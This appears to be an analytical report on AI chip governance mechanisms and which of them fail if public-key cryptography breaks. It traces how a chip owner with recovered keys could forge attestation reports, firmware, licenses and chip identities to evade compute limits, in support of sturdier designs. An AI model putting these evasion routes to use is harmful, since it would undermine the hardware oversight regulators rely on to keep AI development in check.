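# Which AI Chip Governance Mechanisms Fail if Public-Key Cryptography Breaks

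## The cryptography that AI chip governance relies on

AI chip governance is a family of proposals for monitoring or restricting the development of powerful AI systems through the specialized processors used to train and run them. Chips suit this purpose better than data or algorithms because nobody can copy a chip and send it around the world. A few companies, including the designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC, dominate the supply of advanced chips, and a single frontier training run can use more than 100,000 of them. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into AI chips or nearby hardware that reports on, verifies or restricts their use. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a hardened security module on every data center AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating without valid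 firmware and, where required, a current license. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the main designs and the ways an attacker might get around them.

A regulator who relies on a chip governance mechanism is usually far from the chip and sees only messages that appear to come from it. Cryptography lets the regulator check that they do. Much of it is public-key cryptography, in which the holder of a private key can sign a message and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A public-key break means that someone can compute a private key from its public key, by quantum computer or otherwise, for RSA or elliptic-curve systems, the two most widely used families. Whether a mechanism survives a break depends on which cryptographic tools it uses and what it uses them for.

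### The main mechanisms

Most proposals combine a few of the following functions.

- Remote attestation is a signed report by which a device proves its identity and its firmware or software state to a distant verifier. Compute accounting adds meters: the chip counts clock cycles or some other measure of activity and signs the totals. A regulator can then compare them with a legal threshold, such as the 10^26 operations above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run.
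- A usage license is a message authorizing a chip to do a stated amount of work, after which the chip stops or slows. The authorizer that issues it may be a regulator, the manufacturer or a group of parties.
- Location verification gives a regulator evidence of where a chip is, chiefly to catch chips that smugglers have moved in breach of export controls. In one design, servers at known places time the chip's replies to bound its distance.
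- Limits on connected chips restrict the size of the cluster that an owner can assemble. Each chip checks the cryptographic identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it, up to a cap that only a trusted party can raise.
- Usage logs record what a chip has done, in a form that exposes later edits and deletions.

In 2024 CNAS found that chips already on sale from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia had many of the features needed for AI chip governance. These features currently protect phones from unauthorized apps or let cloud companies check their own servers.

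### The tools

A hash function computes a short fingerprint of data, and finding other data with the same fingerprint is infeasible. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Changing 12 to 13 in the log entry "chip 4417 ran for 12 hours" changes about half the bits of its fingerprint. A company that gives a regulator a file's fingerprint cannot later swap the file without the regulator noticing.

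A Merkle tree extends this to many records. Suppose a company has four daily records, Monday to Thursday. It hashes each record, hashes the four fingerprints in pairs, and hashes the two results together into a single root, which it gives to the regulator. To prove later that Tuesday's record was in the set, the company hands over that record, Monday's fingerprint, and the combined fingerprint of Wednesday and Thursday. The regulator then recomputes the root and checks that it matches the original. For a million records, the proof needs only about 20 fingerprints.

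Neither tool involves a key, so neither shows who made a record. A message authentication code (MAC), a short tag made and checked with the same secret key, does this for two parties who share the key and trust each other. If chip 4417 and the regulator share a key, the chip can tag its report of 12 hours, and the regulator can recompute the tag and compare the two. The tag would be weak evidence in court, since the regulator could have made it too. Shared-key encryption uses the same kind of key to hide the content of a message. AES-256 is the usual choice where designers want a wide security margin. Nvidia's H100 chip has dedicated AES circuitry for traffic between the chip and the rest of the server. O'Gara and colleagues suggest similar circuitry on the links between chips, so that whoever hands out the keys controls how many chips can work together.

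A digital signature is a value that the signer computes with a private key and that anyone with the public key can check. In a toy version of RSA, the signer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. To sign a message whose fingerprint is 5, the signer raises 5 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and takes the remainder, 14. Anyone can check the signature by raising 14 to the 3rd power and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 5. Real RSA keys replace 33 with a number of 600 digits or more. Elliptic-curve signatures do the same job with much shorter keys. The private key is a secret number, and the public key is the point on a curve reached by adding a fixed starting point to itself that many times.

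Unlike a MAC, a signature can serve as transferable proof, meaning evidence that convinces a third party who shares no secret with the device or the verifier. Designers of governance schemes often choose signatures for this reason. For example, two governments that distrust each other can both check the same signed report.

Key agreement lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret over a line that others can read. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 23 and 5. The chip picks a secret number, 7, divides 5 to the 7th power by 23, and sends the remainder, 17. A server picks 8 as its secret and sends 16 by the same rule. The chip then raises 16 to the 7th power, the server raises 17 to the 8th, and each divides by 23 to get the same remainder, 18, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper sees only 17 and 16 pass over the line. In practice the parties use far larger numbers or an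 elliptic curve, and then use the shared secret to encrypt their messages with AES.

A certificate chain lets a verifier confirm whose public key is whose. The manufacturer uses its root key to sign a factory's public key, and the factory uses its key to sign the public key of chip 4417. The chip then signs the report, either with its device identity key or with another key certified by it. A verifier who starts with only the root public key can check each signature in turn, so trust in every chip below depends on the root key.

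The last component is the nonce, a random number used only once. The verifier sends the chip a nonce, such as 839201, and the chip signs it together with its report. Each check uses a new nonce, so the chip's owner cannot pass a later check by replaying an old report.

### What a public-key break does

Every public key determines its private key. In the toy example, anyone who notices that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out the secret 7 with a little arithmetic. With numbers of the size used in practice, security depends on the fact that nobody has published a practical way to find the factors on an ordinary computer. Elliptic-curve keys are similar in that adding a point to itself a secret number of times is easy, but recovering that number from the result is hard.

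In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that closes both gaps. For RSA it turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. The remainders of 5, 5 squared, 5 cubed and so on after division by 33 repeat every 10 steps. Halfway through the cycle, at the 5th power, the remainder is 23, and its neighbors 22 and 24 share the factors 11 and 3 with 33. An ordinary computer has no fast way to find the length of the cycle when the number has 600 digits, but a quantum computer does. A variant of the method recovers elliptic-curve keys. The work grows roughly with the cube of the key's length, so doubling the key makes the attack about eight times harder, which is little comfort once a suitable machine exists. (How large and fast that machine must be is a separate matter.)

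Signatures, key agreement and certificate chains built on RSA or elliptic curves therefore fail together. The tools without a public key are in a different position. Lov Grover's algorithm of 1996 speeds up a blind search, but only to the square root of the number of possibilities, and a related quantum method finds collisions, which are pairs of inputs with the same fingerprint, somewhat faster than ordinary search does. The approximate numbers of steps are these:

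| Task | Ordinary computer | Quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Find an AES-256 key | 2^256 | 2^128 |
| Find an input that matches a given SHA-256 fingerprint | 2^256 | 2^128 |
| Find any two inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint | 2^128 | 2^85 |
| Find any two inputs with the same SHA-384 fingerprint | 2^192 | 2^128 |

A quantum computer that performed a billion Grover steps a second would need about 10^22 years to complete 2^128 of them, and a hundred such machines would cut the time only tenfold. The method behind the lower 2^85 figure also needs quantum-accessible memory for about 2^85 entries, far more than all the storage that exists. SHA-256 therefore keeps an adequate margin, and a designer who wants a larger one can use SHA-384. A MAC built from either function with a 256-bit secret is similarly safe.

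### Reading secrets and forging signatures

A break in public-key cryptography lets an adversary read encrypted conversations and forge signatures. Anyone who recorded a conversation can recover the secret key from its key agreement and decrypt the content, even years later. An adversary who computes a private key can also sign anything its owner could have signed, and no check can distinguish the forgeries from real signatures.

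Chip governance depends mostly on digital signatures, though public discussion of the quantum threat has focused mostly on decryption, because adversaries can collect encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when they are able. An authorizer could publish a usage license without harm, as long as no one else can write a valid one. An attestation report is useful to a regulator only if an ordinary computer running a script could not have produced it. One forged root signature could authorize thousands of chips, while a regime could still function if every message it exchanged leaked. Secrecy does matter for some purposes. Chip owners want their model weights kept confidential, and a limit on connected chips that works through encrypted links fails if outsiders can work out the link keys.

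Broken encryption and forged signatures also do harm at different times. Once the encryption is broken, an attacker can decrypt traffic recorded earlier, and no later upgrade can prevent that. A forged license does harm only while some chip or verifier still trusts the old public key, so replacing the key in time prevents the harm. Keys are easier to replace in software than in chips, whose root public keys the manufacturer may have fixed in silicon. Replacing keys also doesn't by itself protect old signed records, which someone may need to rely on long after the keys have become unsafe.

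### The adversary

The adversary is anyone who wants to evade the mechanism, such as a state, a smuggler's customer, or a company that wants to train a model above a legal limit. It owns the chips, or at least has them in its building, and controls their power, cooling and network connections. It also sees every public key in the system, because the designs require these keys to be shared. In the compute accounting scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, for example, the chip shares its public key with the outside world before it takes any measurement.

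Whether the adversary can also open the hardware varies from case to case. CNAS distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and warned that commercial security features typically do not withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Much of the field's engineering effort has therefore gone into tamper resistance, to keep the private key inside the chip. A public-key break bypasses this protection entirely, because the adversary can compute the same key from published information without touching the chip. An adversary who computes a manufacturer's root key can also vouch for any number of chips, including ones that do not exist, whereas physical extraction yields only one chip's secret per chip opened.

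The adversary still cannot guess a 256-bit secret, find a second file with the same fingerprint as a given file, or send signals faster than light. If it cannot open the hardware, it also cannot learn a shared secret stored in a chip, unless the chip got that secret through a key agreement that the adversary recorded.

### The position in December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies assessed that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". Until recently, it was reasonable to expect a public-key break to come from quantum computers, sometime in the 2030s.

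The agencies' reassurance does not rule out an attack that is very expensive per key. Such an attack would not be a widespread threat to the internet, which uses a vast number of keys, but it could be a serious threat to a governance scheme in which one root key is used to authenticate every chip of a given generation and the adversary may have a state's budget.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies, which are withholding their methods, said the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reported that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security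 Centre, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat.

Neither the governments nor the companies have named the affected systems. The public does not know whether RSA, some elliptic curves or something else is weaker than cryptographers had thought, or by how much. A public-key break need not come from a quantum computer. A mathematical shortcut that runs on ordinary machines would have the same consequences for a chip's keys, and it could arrive with less warning because nobody can watch it being developed. The NSA seems to treat the discoveries as an addition to the quantum threat, since its press release lists them "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing".

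Outsiders have tried to infer more from the technical guidance that the NSA published the same day. In a passage quoted in *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026), the agency tells operators to look for algorithms outside its approved suites, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves such as P-256 are likely broken or much weaker than believed, and that RSA and P-384 might do as a stopgap. Valsorda maintains a widely used cryptography library and knows the agency's habits, but this remains an inference. Garrett, a firmware security developer, points out that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm of each kind, so an algorithm's absence from the list doesn't show that it is insecure. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects other hints. A source told the security writer Bruce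 Schneier that P-256 was broken in the cryptographer's sense, which can mean that the attack is still impractical. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare received a briefing, advised assuming that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Prince's assumption is the prudent one for judging a mechanism meant to last the life of a chip.

Hash functions look safe from whatever the companies found. NIST's post-quantum standards include a signature scheme built entirely from hash functions, so a discovery that doesn't break those standards presumably doesn't break the hash functions that scheme uses.

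The guidance concerns US national security systems, but part of it applies to AI chips almost word for word. The NSA's press release singled out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the built-in keys and code a device uses to start checking everything else, because owners may find them "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition". The NSA told operators to list every public-key algorithm and firmware check they depend on, and to plan for replacing hardware where necessary. From January 1, 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight technology companies, not including Nvidia, endorsed the government's call in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*.

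Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed in June 2026, sets the deadlines for the rest of the US government. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, it requires high-value assets and high-impact systems to move to post-quantum key establishment by 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 2031, with full migration by 2035. Otto gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal transition, which is hard to reconcile with the later dates unless it refers only to the most urgent systems. Matishak and Martin's more detailed account puts key establishment before signatures, which makes sense for a government worried about recorded secrets being decrypted later, but chip governance needs signatures to move first.

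NIST's main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures, and ML-DSA could replace the signatures used today. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical attack, found by unreleased models, on the lattice mathematics behind both standards. According to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026), outside cryptographers judged it less practical than existing attacks, which are already infeasible. NIST (2026) replied on December 3 that it had assessed the work and remained confident in its standards. Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run, which matters more for a key fixed in silicon than for one that a software update can replace.

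## How to find the cryptographic weak point in a governance mechanism

Descriptions of governance mechanisms usually name the main cryptography, such as encrypted links or signed reports, but often omit what that cryptography depends on. The following steps trace those dependencies.

1. State the claim that the mechanism must support, as a fact about the world. "The links use AES-256" is a fact about the design. "No more than 1,000 of these chips can train a model together at full speed" is a claim that a regulator cares about.
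2. List every message that the verifier or the chip accepts as genuine. Include messages that the proposal treats as housekeeping, such as firmware updates and changes of settings. Someone checking attestation reports, for example, also relies on signed lists of approved firmware.
3. Name the key and the algorithm behind each message. If a proposal says only that chips authenticate each other, assume RSA or an elliptic curve until the designer says otherwise.
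4. Follow each key up to its root. For a public key, ask who certified it. For a shared secret, ask how both sides got it, and for a stored fingerprint, ask who put it there. The trail ends at something that rests on no other message, such as a value that the factory burned into the chip.
5. Suppose that the adversary has recovered each RSA or elliptic-curve private key on the trail. Ask what it could forge or read, for how many chips, and whether it would need physical access to them.
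6. Ask whether anyone can change the root in the field, and what the chip would check before accepting a new one.

### The firmware underneath

The most common mistake is to examine only the most visible cryptography and not how its keys are created. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) reconstructs how Nvidia's H100 protects data that passes between the chip and the server's main processor. It lists 44 session keys, which protect different kinds of traffic with shared-key encryption or MACs. A public-key break would not directly affect either method. But the chip and its driver derive all 44 keys from one master secret, which they agree on in a handshake at startup. If the handshake uses an elliptic curve, as such handshakes usually do, anyone who recorded it could recover the master secret after a break and compute all the session keys.

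If the factory installs the secret directly, the mechanism avoids this problem but may still be exposed through its firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip's processors. Suppose chip 4417 counts its hours of work and tags each monthly total with a MAC, using a 256-bit secret from the factory. The adversary can't guess the secret, but it doesn't need to if it can get the chip to run altered firmware. The altered firmware halves the count, the chip tags the false total with its real secret, and the regulator's check passes.

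Secure boot is meant to prevent this. When the chip powers on, it runs a small program, the boot ROM, from read-only memory. This program loads the next piece of firmware and checks the manufacturer's signature on it, using a public key the chip already trusts. If the signature is valid, that firmware runs and checks the next piece in the same way. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) explains that startup halts if any check fails.

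On the H100, a small security processor's boot ROM checks the processor's firmware, and the security processor then checks the first firmware for the chip's main control processor. Nvidia typically ships the control processor's firmware with its driver releases. So at startup the server sends the chip a firmware image with the public keys and signatures needed to check it. In a governance setting, the server belongs to the adversary, and only the signature distinguishes Nvidia's firmware from the adversary's.

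An adversary who has computed the signing key can run whatever firmware it likes. Rollback protection doesn't prevent this. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes rollback protection as a rule that a chip runs only firmware whose version number is higher than a value in its secure memory. This stops an owner from reinstalling an old, genuine version with a known flaw, but a forger can pick any version number. If the chip then raises its stored value to match, a forged image with the highest possible number would also block all later genuine updates.

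Requiring several signatures adds only a little protection if public-key cryptography breaks. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes that chips accept new governance rules only when enough authorized parties, such as five of nine governments, have signed them. This protects against one stolen key or one government acting alone. But if all nine use the same kind of key, an adversary who can break that kind has to recover five keys instead of one, which matters only if each recovery requires a lot of time or computing power.

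Secure boot already has physical weaknesses. An attacker can disturb a chip's supply voltage while it checks a signature, so that an invalid signature passes. This takes careful work on each chip, and Petrie and Aarne note that designers can defend against it by repeating the check. A forged signature would pass however many times the chip checked it, and the attacker could copy the forged firmware to 100,000 chips like any other file.

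Many systems also use measured boot, in which each stage records a fingerprint of the next before running it but doesn't block it. These fingerprints remain reliable after a public-key break, so if read-only code records the first one, forged firmware can't avoid leaving a trace. That trace is useful only if it reaches the regulator in a report the adversary can't forge, which depends on how the chip authenticates its attestation reports.

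### What read-only memory changes

Forged firmware can't alter code or circuits that the manufacturer has built permanently into the chip. Whether this protects a mechanism depends on what those parts do.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares three designs for metering a chip's work. One scatters thousands of security blocks across the chip, each with its own signature-checking circuit and a public key in read-only memory. Even 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Forged firmware can't bypass the blocks because they check signatures in fixed circuitry. However, they accept usage licenses with elliptic-curve signatures, so forged licenses would satisfy all of them, and nobody could replace their keys. A second design reuses the activity counters already in the H100. Ansari considers it the weakest against an adversary because firmware can reach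 the counters. The third puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip to monitor everything going in and out. This design is easier to protect physically, but the processor takes its rules from signed updates, so its security depends on the update keys.

A chip may also keep only a public key in read-only memory and use it to check firmware that the manufacturer can replace. This stops the owner from substituting a different key, but not an adversary who can forge signatures that the original key accepts, and the manufacturer can't repair the chip afterwards. Where practical, it is safer to store the hash of one approved firmware image instead. The chip will then run only that image, and the check needs only a hash function, but nobody can ever fix a bug in the firmware.

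If the root key sits in rewritable memory, the manufacturer can replace it, but must do so before the break. D'Onghia and Lioy explain that revoking a compromised key often involves a firmware update that carries the new public key. If the chip checks that update only against the old key, after a break it can't distinguish the manufacturer's new key from an adversary's. An owner who hopes to benefit from the break also has a reason to delay the update. Petrie and colleagues suggest making chips stop unless they regularly receive a license that specifies the minimum firmware version. With three-month licenses, an owner could delay an update for at most three months. The licenses need signatures too, so this works only if the authorizer begins switching to new keys while the old ones are still safe.

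Some hardware can't switch to post-quantum algorithms until its maker provides new firmware. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) reports that Thales added these algorithms to its Luna hardware security modules, which organizations use to guard signing keys, through a firmware update in late 2024. Owners of modules without such an update have to replace them, which is expensive. Trusted platform modules, the security chips built into many servers and laptops, also depend on firmware from their manufacturers. An authorizer might therefore be ready to sign with post-quantum keys long before deployed chips can check the signatures.

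### A worked example: limits on connected chips

Training a frontier model requires many chips that exchange data at very high speed, so limiting the connections between them also limits training. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues call an "adjustable cap", chips check each other's identities and a trusted party can change the limit. Encrypting the links within a cluster would reinforce the cap.

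Petrie and Aarne set out how chips could form such an encrypted cluster:

1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which others.
2. The guarantee processor on each chip asks an outside governance system for permission, and receives an approval certificate and the public keys of the chips it wants to reach. In a decentralized version it looks up the keys in a local table instead.
3. The processor generates a random session key, encrypts it with each receiver's public key and sends it.
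4. The receivers decrypt the session key, check the approval if the rules require it, and use the key to read the sender's data.

The data itself is encrypted with AES-GCM, a form of AES that also attaches a MAC-like tag to each message. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast chip-to-chip links would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. They say the guarantee processor's public-key cryptography should ideally be quantum-secure, but a design that used RSA or elliptic curves would be vulnerable. Other designs would use a key agreement to produce the link keys.

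Take the claim that no more than 1,000 chips can work together at full speed. In a design with today's usual algorithms, each chip accepts five kinds of message that bear on it:

| Message | What makes it genuine | Where trust in it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Signature | Manufacturer's root key |
| Instruction to change the cap | Signature | Authorizer's public key, stored in the chip |
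| Another chip's identity | Certificate and signature | Manufacturer's root key |
| Link key | Key agreement or public-key encryption | Public keys of the two chips |
| Data on the link | AES-GCM tag | Link key |

In this design, the AES-GCM layer fails outright because its link keys arrive through public-key messages. It would survive if the factory had installed the keys. In Petrie and Aarne's version, an adversary who recovers one chip's private key can open every session key that other chips send to it. A key agreement with new secrets for each session would force the adversary to repeat the work for each session. Whoever gets a link key can read the data and insert messages that the receiving chip will accept, because the same key makes and checks the authentication tags.

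The identity check also fails outright. With a permitted chip's private key, the adversary could set up an ordinary computer that impersonates that chip and passes data to a second cluster. The chips in the first cluster would count it as one chip, however many chips the second cluster contained. O'Gara and colleagues pointed out that a few compromised devices could act as bridges, carrying averaged gradients (the adjustments that training makes to a model) between supposedly separate clusters. If public-key cryptography broke, the adversary would not need to open even those few devices.

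Forging an instruction to change the cap is even simpler. One forged signature from the authorizer's key can raise the cap to any number, and it works on every chip unless the design ties each instruction to a particular chip. This layer fails, and so does the firmware layer, where a forged update can remove the check. The claim would still fail if a designer protected the cap instructions with a shared secret instead of a signature, because the firmware controls whether the cap is enforced.

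In a "fixed set", the manufacturer builds a group of chips into a pod, with fast connections inside it and only slow ones to the outside. If the wiring itself imposes the limit, a public-key break doesn't affect it, because a forged signature can't add a cable or speed up a port. But the limit works only if the outside connection is slow enough. An H100's standard connection to its server carries about 128 gigabytes a second, roughly a seventh of what its chip-to-chip links carry, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner could use that connection to join chips together with some loss of speed. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken the limit further. Pods are also awkward to maintain, because chips in large clusters fail fairly often and the owner needs a way to swap them.

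Some fixed sets rely on more than wiring. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a hardware root of trust helps to detect altered firmware or added chips and disables the pod in response. Forged firmware could defeat this protection. In the version from Petrie and colleagues, the chips enforce the limits without any change to the wiring. They agree on which chips belong to the cluster, check that its total computing power is below a threshold, and slow down all traffic to the outside. They might also lift the limits for a workload that a regulator has signed. If this version used RSA or elliptic-curve keys, it would fail in the same way as the adjustable cap.

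### Four verdicts

Tracing a mechanism in this way leads to one of four verdicts.

- A mechanism fails outright if an adversary with a recovered private key can make its main claim false while every check still passes. The adjustable cap is an example.
- A mechanism fails in part if some of its claims hold and others don't. A wired pod that also sends signed reports about tampering would still limit outside connections, but the regulator could no longer trust a report that the pod was intact.
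- A mechanism survives if its enrollment and firmware survive when its routine messages use only shared secrets or hash functions. Enrollment is the step in which the chip and the verifier first get the keys or fingerprints they will use. The meter on chip 4417 belongs here. Its reports remain reliable if the factory delivered the secret to both sides without a breakable key agreement and the chip rejects forged firmware. On a chip that still accepts firmware with RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, the same meter fails outright.
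- A mechanism is unaffected if nothing it relies on, at any point on the trail, depends on a public key. A limit that comes entirely from wiring qualifies.

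## Remote attestation when chip identity keys can be recovered

A regulator can learn which firmware a chip has booted by reading the chip's attestation report. Nvidia added attestation to its data center GPUs so that customers using chips in someone else's building could check them before sending confidential data. Under chip governance, a regulator would use the same feature to check on the chips' owner.

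### How an H100 attests

Gu and colleagues intercepted an H100's certificates and reports to reconstruct the procedure, and a 2023 white paper from Nvidia adds details about the keys. It works like this:

1. At manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique private key, the device identity key, into fuses on the chip. The company keeps the matching public key, issues a certificate for it, and destroys all other copies of the private key.
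2. At each full reset, the chip mixes a fused secret with fingerprints of its firmware to produce another private key, the attestation key. The same firmware always gives the same key. The chip certifies this key with its device identity key.
3. The verifier collects five certificates. The chip supplies those for its attestation key and its identity key. The driver supplies one for the provisioner that vouched for the chip, one for the chip model, and Nvidia's root certificate. In case someone has tampered with the driver, the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy.
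4. The verifier checks the signatures in the chain and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
5. The verifier sends a random nonce of at least 128 bits. The chip returns a report containing the nonce, details that identify its driver and firmware, and 64 records with fingerprints of its components and settings. It signs the report with the attestation key.
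6. The verifier checks the signature, downloads Nvidia's signed lists of approved fingerprints for that driver and firmware, and compares them with the report. A mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

The white paper describes the identity key as an ECC-384 key pair, which almost certainly means the NIST curve P-384. Nvidia is less explicit about the signature on the report. Its more recent white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), leaves algorithms out of its scope. But Nvidia's documentation for the GB200 switch system, updated in March 2026, lists ECDSA (the standard elliptic-curve signature) on P-384, with SHA-384 as the hash function, for every component that attests. The GPU very likely uses the same method. If Valsorda is right that the newly discovered weaknesses affect 256-bit curves but not P-384, the GPU's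 own keys may be safe for now, though a general public-key break would still compromise them.

The verifier also relies on signatures outside this chain. Nvidia's lists of approved fingerprints have their own certificate chain, and an adversary who forged a list could make altered firmware look approved. The revocation service signs its answers too. A regulator may instead leave the checking to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns the result as a signed token. If that token reaches the regulator through the owner's software, an adversary who can forge it doesn't need to forge a chip's report. The service signs tokens with a key whose certificate lasts only 24 hours. This helps if recovering the key takes longer than a day, but only while the longer-lived key that signs the certificate is safe.

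### What each recovered key allows

| Recovered key | What the adversary can forge | Chips affected | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | Reports from a real chip | One | New firmware gives the chip a new key, which the adversary can also recover |
| Device identity key | Certificates for new attestation keys, and so any report from that chip | One | None on the chip, because the key is in fuses; Nvidia can only revoke its certificate |
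| Provisioner or model key | Identity certificates for chips that do not exist | Any number | Revoke the certificate above them, which also cuts off the genuine chips that depend on it |
| Manufacturer's root key | Entire certificate chains | Any number, of any model under that root | Put a new root key in every verifier and certify every genuine chip again |

Suppose chip 4417 ran for 700 hours last month on firmware its owner had altered. With the attestation key, the owner can use an ordinary computer to sign a report that gives 300 hours and lists the approved firmware. The identity key lets the owner do the same after Nvidia updates the firmware, without recovering each new attestation key.

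A company could also forge identities for chips that don't exist, attribute its permitted work to 1,000 of them, and use 1,000 real chips for something else. It would not need Nvidia's root key, since the provisioner's key is enough to sign a new chip's identity certificate.

Nvidia kept the chips' public keys, so it could limit the damage by recertifying them under a post-quantum root key, without modifying the chips. An adversary could then no longer create identities for chips that don't exist, and would have to recover a separate identity key for each chip it wanted to impersonate. At a million dollars per key, impersonating 10,000 chips would cost $10 billion. But if a laptop could recover a key in a few minutes, the new root key would do little to stop an owner from lying about its own chips.

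### Why nonces and tamper-proof packaging don't help

A nonce shows that someone signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce, but not that the signer was a chip. Nvidia's attestation service stores each nonce for 24 hours and rejects a second report that uses it for the same device. A forger with the recovered key doesn't need to reuse a report, because they can put the new nonce in a false one and sign it.

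Tamper-proof packaging only makes the private key hard to extract from the chip. Gu and colleagues describe probing a chip's wiring as difficult and likely to destroy the silicon, but once public-key cryptography is broken, the owner can compute the key from the chip's certificate without probing the chip.

Nvidia runs a public web service that provides the certificates, and users can look up a particular GPU by an identifier embedded in the chip. An adversary could therefore impersonate a chip it has never owned. Closing the service wouldn't stop an owner from impersonating its own chips, since each chip sends its certificate to the server whenever it attests.

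Unlike a remote verifier, an inspector with physical access to a chip could move it to a trusted server with no other device attached, and could then be fairly sure that the attestation responses came from that chip. Checking 100,000 chips this way would be slow, and it would not reliably show what the chips had done before the inspection.

### Governance claims that fail with attestation

Compute accounting fails outright if it relies on these signatures, because a company could forge its reports even if the meters inside its chips were accurate. For example, a company with 10,000 H100s that each average 4 × 10^14 operations a second would pass the 10^26-operation threshold after about 290 days. If it forged reports showing 40% of the true count, the regulator would see only 4 × 10^25 operations at that point.

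Proof that a chip runs restrictive firmware fails too. If the chip checks firmware with a post-quantum signature, it will still reject forged firmware. But the owner could keep running an old, genuine version with a known flaw. Attestation would normally reveal this, since the old version has a different fingerprint. With the chip's recovered identity key, however, the owner could sign a false report that the new version is installed.

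Workload certificates are signed statements of what a chip ran, such as the training code, the data and the resulting model, so they cover more than meters do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes them in the on-chip part of a scheme that states could use to check each other's compliance. The scheme aims partly to confirm that AI models and their outputs came from the process the developer declared. With a recovered key, the developer could produce a certificate for a harmless training run that never took place. Even without a cryptographic break, the paper lists as an open research challenge how to verify a workload's code, and the location of its model and data, when the owner may be trying to disguise them.

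Property attestation applies the same idea to particular facts about a model. A company might want to prove that it fine-tuned a model on a certain dataset without showing the regulator the model or the dataset. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for large language models on an H100 and an Intel processor. The system runs in a confidential virtual machine, a section of the server whose memory the processor protects from the server's owner. It hashes the inputs, runs the job on the processor and the GPU, hashes the outputs, and records the hashes with the GPU's attestation. The processor tags this record with a message authentication code (MAC). A protected program called the quoting enclave checks the tag and signs the record, producing a "quote" that outsiders can verify.

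Large datasets don't fit in protected memory. The Pile, a common training dataset, is over 800 gigabytes, and training software usually reads datasets like it from disk in random order. PAL\*M therefore uses a multiset hash, which combines the records' fingerprints into one value that doesn't depend on their order. PAL\*M as a whole adds less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked their protocol with Tamarin, a tool for formally proving properties of security protocols. The proof assumes that only the attestation mechanism can use the signing key, and a public-key break makes that assumption false. An adversary with the key that signs the processor's quotes could forge a quote linking any model to any dataset. They might also need a matching GPU attestation, which they could forge or obtain from a real chip. An adversary with only the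 GPU's key could trick a genuine virtual machine into sending work to an impostor GPU, so the processor would issue a genuine quote for a result that might be false.

The fingerprints in an old quote would still identify a particular model, but the quote would no longer prove how the company had made it. The multiset hash also needs checking, because some versions rely on the discrete logarithm problem. Shor's algorithm also solves that problem, so an adversary might be able to find two datasets with the same fingerprint.

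### The server's processor must attest too

A GPU can report a simple meter reading by itself, but workload certificates and property attestation also depend on the server's main processor, which prepares the code and data before the GPU receives them. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that confidential computing on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips requires a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, the features that create confidential virtual machines.

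A verifier therefore needs evidence from both the CPU and the GPU. Intel's attestation service checks the TDX quote, forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service, and includes Nvidia's signed result in its own. A draft at the IETF, the internet standards body, defines a similar combined result for TDX machines with Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the same arrangement on the newer B200 and reports that confidential mode slowed training on eight GPUs by 10% to 13%. A regulator who demanded this evidence for every training run would therefore slow training noticeably.

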